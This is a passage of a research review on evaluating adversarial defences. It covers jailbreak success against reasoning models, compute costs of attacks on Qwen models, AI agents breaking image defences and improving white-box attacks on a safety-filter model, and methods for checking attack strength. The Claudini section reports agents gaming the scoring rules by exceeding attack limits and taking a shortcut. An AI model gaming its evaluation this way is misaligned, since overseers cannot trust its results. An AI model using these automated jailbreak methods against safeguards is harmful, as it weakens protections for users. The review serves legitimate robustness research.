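On tasks with a clear correct answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text in the prompt, attack success usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Resisting stronger attacks took more reasoning. On requests for help with harmful activities, longer reasoning made little difference, and an automated attacker with up to 25 attempts usually succeeded quickly. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the task. The attacker could often find a harmless-looking version of a request that the model's rules allowed it to answer,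 and the grader still counted the answer as harmful.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Longer reasoning therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful but gives far less protection than a cryptographic key.

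The white-box test gave the attacker the unrealistic power to feed arbitrary numbers directly into the model in place of words. With no limit on the size of these numbers, the attack soon succeeded nearly every time. They could grow to over a thousand times their usual size, so this resembles an image attack without a perturbation bound. When Zaremba and colleagues capped the size, longer reasoning helped the model resist, but an attack with enough of these inputs still worked well at every level they tested. They were also less sure that the capped attack was as strong as it could be.

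Later papers found limits to the benefit of longer reasoning. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that it also helps smaller open models resist attacks if the reasoning stays hidden, but consistently makes them less robust if the attacker can access the intermediate steps, as a white-box attacker can. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, for instance after adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement such training, not replace it.

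### The price of a jailbreak

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they require, because one query can take far more computation than another. It compares a white-box gradient attack with two attacks that need no access to the model's weights. One fills in ready-made templates, and the other uses a second language model to revise the request. The table gives the average computation, in trillions of operations, needed to reach a 50% success rate on three Qwen2.5 models.

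| Parameters | Gradient attack | Revision by a second model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. Much of that increase is probably because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and so takes more computation to run. But the largest model was also somewhat harder to attack, since the gradient attack's success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. Templates still succeeded 94% of the time, with about a seventeenth of the computation. For text, a simpler attack can therefore be a better choice than one that uses white-box access and extra compute.

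A defence can also make one attack less effective and another more effective. Extra safety training for another model, Qwen3-4B, lowered the success rate of the attack that uses a second language model from 98% to 75%, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should try to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, even if some still succeed. Nasr and colleagues deny that a defence is secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Current prices support the second view. The gradient attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* took three to ten hours on one processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. A determined attacker could still afford a hundred times that. But these attacks used at most ten steps, so they don't show how much it would cost to break the more resistant models.

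### Agents that attack image defences

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020 and concluded from this that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, offer a way to test that conclusion. If they can study a defence and design an attack on it, an attacker can use compute to get the insight the attack requires.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break image defences. An agent receives a description of a defence and its code, and has to produce adversarial images that fool the defence. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The table shows the share of defences that the agents broke.

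| Agent | Simplified defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The simplified defences also come from the literature, but the course's designers rewrote them to be easy to analyse. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to the difficulty of working with messy research code, although the two groups contain different defences. The newer model, Opus 4, did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the simplified defences but broke more than twice as many of the real ones.

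These figures don't measure how many defences are breakable. An agent may fail because a defence is robust or because the agent can't handle the code. The researchers began with 211 suitable papers but couldn't run the code from 165 of them, often because it relied on outdated software, which left 46. In the longer account of an earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, they also warn that a successful attack doesn't definitively show that a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings.

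Successful attacks on some of the defences had already been published, so a model could have seen them in training. This probably didn't inflate the early scores much, since an agent's success rate did not improve significantly even when the researchers gave it the paper describing the attack. An agent can also sometimes succeed without understanding how a defence works, because searches that ignore gradients break some defences.

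The best result still shows that agents can automate some of this work, though the models tested were far from replacing experts. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so 37% probably understates what current agents can do.

### Agents that improve attack algorithms

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave agents the different task of writing better white-box attack algorithms for language models. An agent started with a library of 33 published methods, their results, and a program that scored each new method under a fixed compute budget. It then proposed a method, tested it and studied the result, usually repeating this cycle about 100 times.

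One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that filters dangerous requests. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, developed its methods on a single request. On 40 new requests, the best published method got 19 past the filter (47.5%), while the best methods from two separate agent runs got 30 and 32 past it (75% and 80%).

On the development request, the published method reached a lower loss than the agent's best method (0.02 compared with 0.13), so its problem wasn't a lack of steps there. On the new requests, its loss was 0.91, compared with 0.23 for the agent's method, which carried over much better.

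The agent's experiments also took little compute. Each had a budget of $10^{15}$ operations, so 100 experiments needed about $10^{17}$, a third of the $3 \times 10^{17}$ allowed for a single attack in the final test. This total excludes the compute used to run the agent itself.

A second experiment compared agents with ordinary automated tuning. The task was to make a model output random sequences of tokens, which doesn't test any particular defence. The tuning program tried 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 published methods, or 2,500 trials. Claude's sixth method beat the best tuned method, and its best method reached about a tenth of the lowest loss achieved by tuning. Changing the algorithm achieved more than a much longer search over settings.

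The agents' methods also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, one of the models that Nasr and colleagues had broken, although the agents had not used it in development. The best published method, after tuning, succeeded on 82% of 50 new tasks, while the best agent-designed methods succeeded on all 50. Each attack was limited to $10^{18}$ operations. The attacks only had to make the model output one particular word, which is simpler than making it misuse a tool.

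Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithms among the agents' attacks. The agents mostly combined published ideas and adjusted settings, with a few new ways to escape when a search got stuck. They also depended heavily on the library. When Claude started with only one published method and internet access, its best loss on the random sequences was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. The agents used compute to make useful improvements to human ideas, but this experiment gives little evidence that compute can replace those ideas.

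The process still needed supervision. After running out of real improvements in one run, Claude began to exploit the scoring rules, for example by exceeding the allowed attack length. This lowered its loss in development but didn't help on the new requests. Another agent, using GPT-5.5, found a shortcut that solved the random-sequence task without producing a better attack, and the researchers told it to stop.

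The size of the agents' advantage also differs between versions of *Claudini*. An earlier abstract gives success rates of 40% for the agent and at most 10% for published methods on the safeguard model, and 100% compared with 56% on Meta-SecAlign. The published methods do much better in the newer version, so the comparison probably depends heavily on their settings and budgets.

*Claudini* and *AutoAdvExBench* test different abilities. An agent in *Claudini* improves a general attack using a score that measures how close it is to success. Attackers broke The Odds are Odd by changing the objective itself, and such a score would not have led them to that idea. *AutoAdvExBench* comes closer to testing for that kind of insight, and agents failed on most of its real defences.

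## What follows for evaluating a defence

Anyone who evaluates a defence has to decide when to stop attacking it. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender must show that no method does, and no list of failed attacks can show that.

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader who finds an error on line 9 can reject the proof without showing that the theorem is false. By the same standard, a reader who learns that an attack was too weak should stop trusting the reported accuracy, even if nobody has broken the defence. This matters because the inventors' own tests are the only evidence for most defences. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed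 new ones. Breaking a defence takes a lot of work, and they report that the team behind the ICLR 2018 study spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a fault in the attack. In each case, an attacker with more options does no better than one with fewer, although the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence's results are better against a stronger attacker.

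- A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack can take many steps towards a higher loss, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a low peak.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the network's weights, beats a white-box attack. The extra knowledge can't hurt the attacker, so the gradients are probably misleading. With thermometer encoding and adversarial training, images made to fool a different network left 67% accuracy, while the inventors' white-box attack left 80%.
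- An attack with no perturbation bound fails on some images. It could have replaced the image with one from another class, so it should always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If 100,000 random points in the box include one, a search that follows the loss upwards should have found one too.
- A much larger bound doesn't make the attack succeed more often. The larger box contains the whole of the smaller one, and usually many more adversarial examples.

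These checks are less informative for random defences, which also defeat most attacks that don't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing a single random draw. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't stopping it, and the attack probably has a fault. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and track how the success rate falls. They also recommend running the attack with the defence removed but with any other changes its inventors made to the network kept, because an attack that fails on that network can't show whether the defence works.

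*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns against treating its checklist as a test that a defence passes or fails. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't satisfy them all.

### Planting an adversarial example

A weak attack might show none of these signs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore test the attack on a network that they know to be vulnerable. For each image, they build that network from the defended one:

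1. They draw 999 random points from inside the allowed box and one point from a corner of it.
2. They run these points and the original image through every layer of the network except the last.
3. They train a new last layer that gives one label to the original image and the inner points, and another label to the corner point. If it can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image.
4. They move the new layer's decision boundary close to the corner point, so that few other inputs get its label.
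5. They run the evaluator's attack on the new network, starting from the original image.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction. An attack that rarely finds this or any other adversarial example can't distinguish a robust network from a vulnerable one. Zimmermann and colleagues require the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also try about as many random points as the attack does, because the test is too easy if random guessing does nearly as well.

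The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed a test of whether their attacks could find a planted adversarial example. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues then broke the other two. In one case, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a programming error let some of the network's internal settings change during the attack. Fixing the error and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised that rate to 100% and cut the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

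The other newly broken defence was a detector. An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In the first, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. In the second, it is one that the detector rejects, and the attack must try to trigger the detector. Without the second version, an attack that ignored the detector could pass whenever the detector happened not to flag its examples. The original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two versions. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

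The test can also miss flaws. One evaluation passed even though its attack tried to move the network away from its predicted label rather than the correct label, and so sometimes corrected an error. The test missed this because the rebuilt network always labels the original image correctly, so the two labels are the same. Four attacks that had broken defences failed the test, which suggests that stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

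An evaluator also has to choose the difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, then checking that random guessing still does much worse.

The planted-example test replaces a model's last layer, which can remove the feature that makes an attack fail. The dummy-class defence made AutoAttack fail by doubling the model's outputs, so a test with an ordinary two-output layer would probably not have revealed the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues say that unusual output layers need their own version of the test.

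### Watching the attack as it runs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that looks for faults in an attack's search for adversarial examples. The program can give six different warnings, each with a suggested fix.

| What sets off the alarm | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or calculating it causes an error | Part of the defence has no usable derivative | Substitute a smooth function in the backward pass (BPDA) |
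| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 points within a distance of 0.001 | The gradient is mostly noise | Average over nearby points or random draws |
| The search found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | The attack code has a bug | Keep the best point found |
| The last ten steps produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | The search stopped too early | Use more or larger steps |
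| The image fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | The attack ignores part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| An attack without a bound fails | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the bug in the third row in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries.

The alarms can also show when a standard attack is using the wrong loss. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network to be so confident that the gradient of its probabilities vanishes. Its accuracy was 99% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% against Auto-PGD with Croce and Hein's alternative loss. For the defence in Turning a Weakness into a Strength, cross-entropy was more effective, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% under the alternative. In both cases, the less effective attack set off the alarm in the last row.

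That alarm also went off for six newer defences, including Carmon and colleagues' network, on which the unbounded attack failed for three or four of the ten images tried. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This seems too strong for accuracy at 8/255, because an attack can get stuck far outside the allowed box and still search the box well. RobustBench's figure for Carmon and colleagues' network has stayed at 59.5% for years. The alarm is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the reported accuracy is wrong. The accuracy can also be wrong when no alarm goes off, since the program checks only for known faults.

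### A report on one imaginary defence

Suppose a team builds Sieve, a CIFAR-10 defence that rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels and passes the result to an adversarially trained network. Sieve correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images. All figures given for Sieve are invented.

The team first states its threat model. The attacker knows the weights and the code, may change each colour value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if Sieve gives any wrong label. Sieve always gives the same answer to the same image, so resubmitting an image doesn't help. If Sieve were random, the team would also have to say how many attempts the attacker gets. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) recommends avoiding randomness where possible, because it is often unnecessary for robustness and can help an attacker who keeps trying.

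The team's first attack is plain PGD, starting from the unaltered image. Rounding makes the gradient zero, so the attack never changes the image and accuracy stays at 90%. Accuracy is still 90% at a bound of 128/255, where the attacker could turn every image grey and reduce Sieve to chance. Random noise within 8/255 makes Sieve misclassify six images, and PGD never finds a planted example. The 90% figure is therefore no evidence that Sieve is robust.

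The team then designs an adaptive attack, using BPDA to get past the rounding. The attack finds the planted example on 98% of images, compared with 6% for random guessing. Accuracy now falls to 18% at a bound of 16/255 and to zero at 32/255, as expected from a working attack. At the claimed bound of 8/255, the team runs the attack for 100 steps from up to 100 starting points, stopping once it succeeds.

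| Runs per image | Accuracy left | Extra images broken | Gradients per extra image broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.0% | 340 | 175 |
| 10 | 53.4% | 26 | 18,900 |
| 100 | 52.1% | 13 | 365,000 |

The last column gives the total extra compute, including compute used on images that survive, divided by the number of extra successes. A successful first run takes only ten gradients on average, so an attacker who can choose any image needs very little compute. But an attacker who must fool the system on a particular image may use a great deal and still fail. A single average of compute per success would hide this difference.

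After 100 runs of the team's white-box attack, Sieve still classifies 521 images correctly. Adversarial images made for an undefended network fool it on 12 of these, and the gradient-free Square Attack fools it on another four. Counting an image as correct only if every attack fails on it lowers accuracy to 50.5%. The team should examine those 16 images, because they show that its white-box attack still misses some adversarial examples.

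Of the 505 images that survived attack, a verifier proves 38 safe and can't settle the other 467. Sieve's true robust accuracy on these test images is therefore between 3.8% and 50.5%. Estimating its accuracy on new images from a sample of 1,000 adds a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

Finally, the team runs the same attacks on the network without the rounding step, and its accuracy under attack is 50.9%. The rounding adds no measurable robustness, so the robustness comes from the adversarial training. The report should include this result, along with the code, the weights and every attack setting, so that others can try to lower the 50.5% measured with rounding.

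### Whether to assume an unlimited attacker

Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. both refuse to limit the attacker's compute, following the practice of security research. The defender has to commit to a design first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Carlini et al. add that worst-case tests are useful even when no attacker exists, for example to find rare failures or to compare machines with people.

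Gilmer and colleagues object that the usual contest has little to do with real attackers. In 2018 they looked for a real product whose attackers needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. The fact-checking case that Zhang and colleagues described in 2026 comes closer. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind.

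Realistic rules can make defence harder as well as easier. A social media site might ban a user after one prohibited upload, which gives an attacker little chance to make repeated queries. But the same user could make large, obvious changes to the picture. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change only the background of MNIST digits, but by any amount, the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell to 0%. Drawing random lines across the digits also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without access to the weights.

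An attacker can even succeed by submitting unaltered images until the network gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on such images. Whether a defence is worth that loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. In a dissenting passage of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote Carlini and colleagues' paper, argues that tests should approximate the conditions in which people will use the system.

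Suppose an undefended network is 95% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under attack. Sieve gives up 5 points on unaltered images and gains up to 50.5 under attack. If a share $p$ of inputs come from attackers, Sieve makes fewer errors overall when

$$p > \frac{5}{5 + 50.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If a better attack later reduced Sieve's accuracy to 10%, the threshold would rise to 33%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation for adversarial logit pairing, which put the threshold at 7.1%. That figure relied on a ten-step attack, and attacks with more steps later nearly defeated a released network trained with adversarial logit pairing. So a defender weighing realistic trade-offs still needs to know how much accuracy survives the strongest available attack.

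Limits on the attacker's resources make sense when the defender can enforce them, for instance by restricting queries, or when evasion takes substantial effort or money. A limit of 100 gradient steps meets neither condition. As an example of the second condition, Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector can be useful if it relies on features that are hard for attackers to change.

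### Why language models are harder to evaluate

*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shift to language models has made these problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. A developer may want a language model never to give instructions for a weapon, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input from which to measure a bounded perturbation. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. The evaluator then has to search over the model's weights as well as its inputs, which can multiply the number of dimensions by a thousand.

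Several parts of the report on Sieve have no good equivalent for language models. If another language model judges whether an answer is harmful, a defence that filters answers in much the same way can get a nearly perfect score and still miss the harmful answers that the judge misses. Accuracy on unaltered inputs has no simple counterpart either, since a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so nobody can repeat an attack on the same system a year later.

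One of the five warning signs is also always present for language models, since human experts routinely beat gradient attacks on them, as Nasr and colleagues noted. A failed gradient attack on a language model is therefore very weak evidence of safety.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that researchers are finally studying real threats instead of toy ones, roughly as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. They still see value in demonstrating attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is clear, but for scientific progress they recommend narrower problems with formal rules. One candidate problem lets the attacker add only a fixed-length prefix to a harmful request. Evaluators could then compare defences under the same rules.
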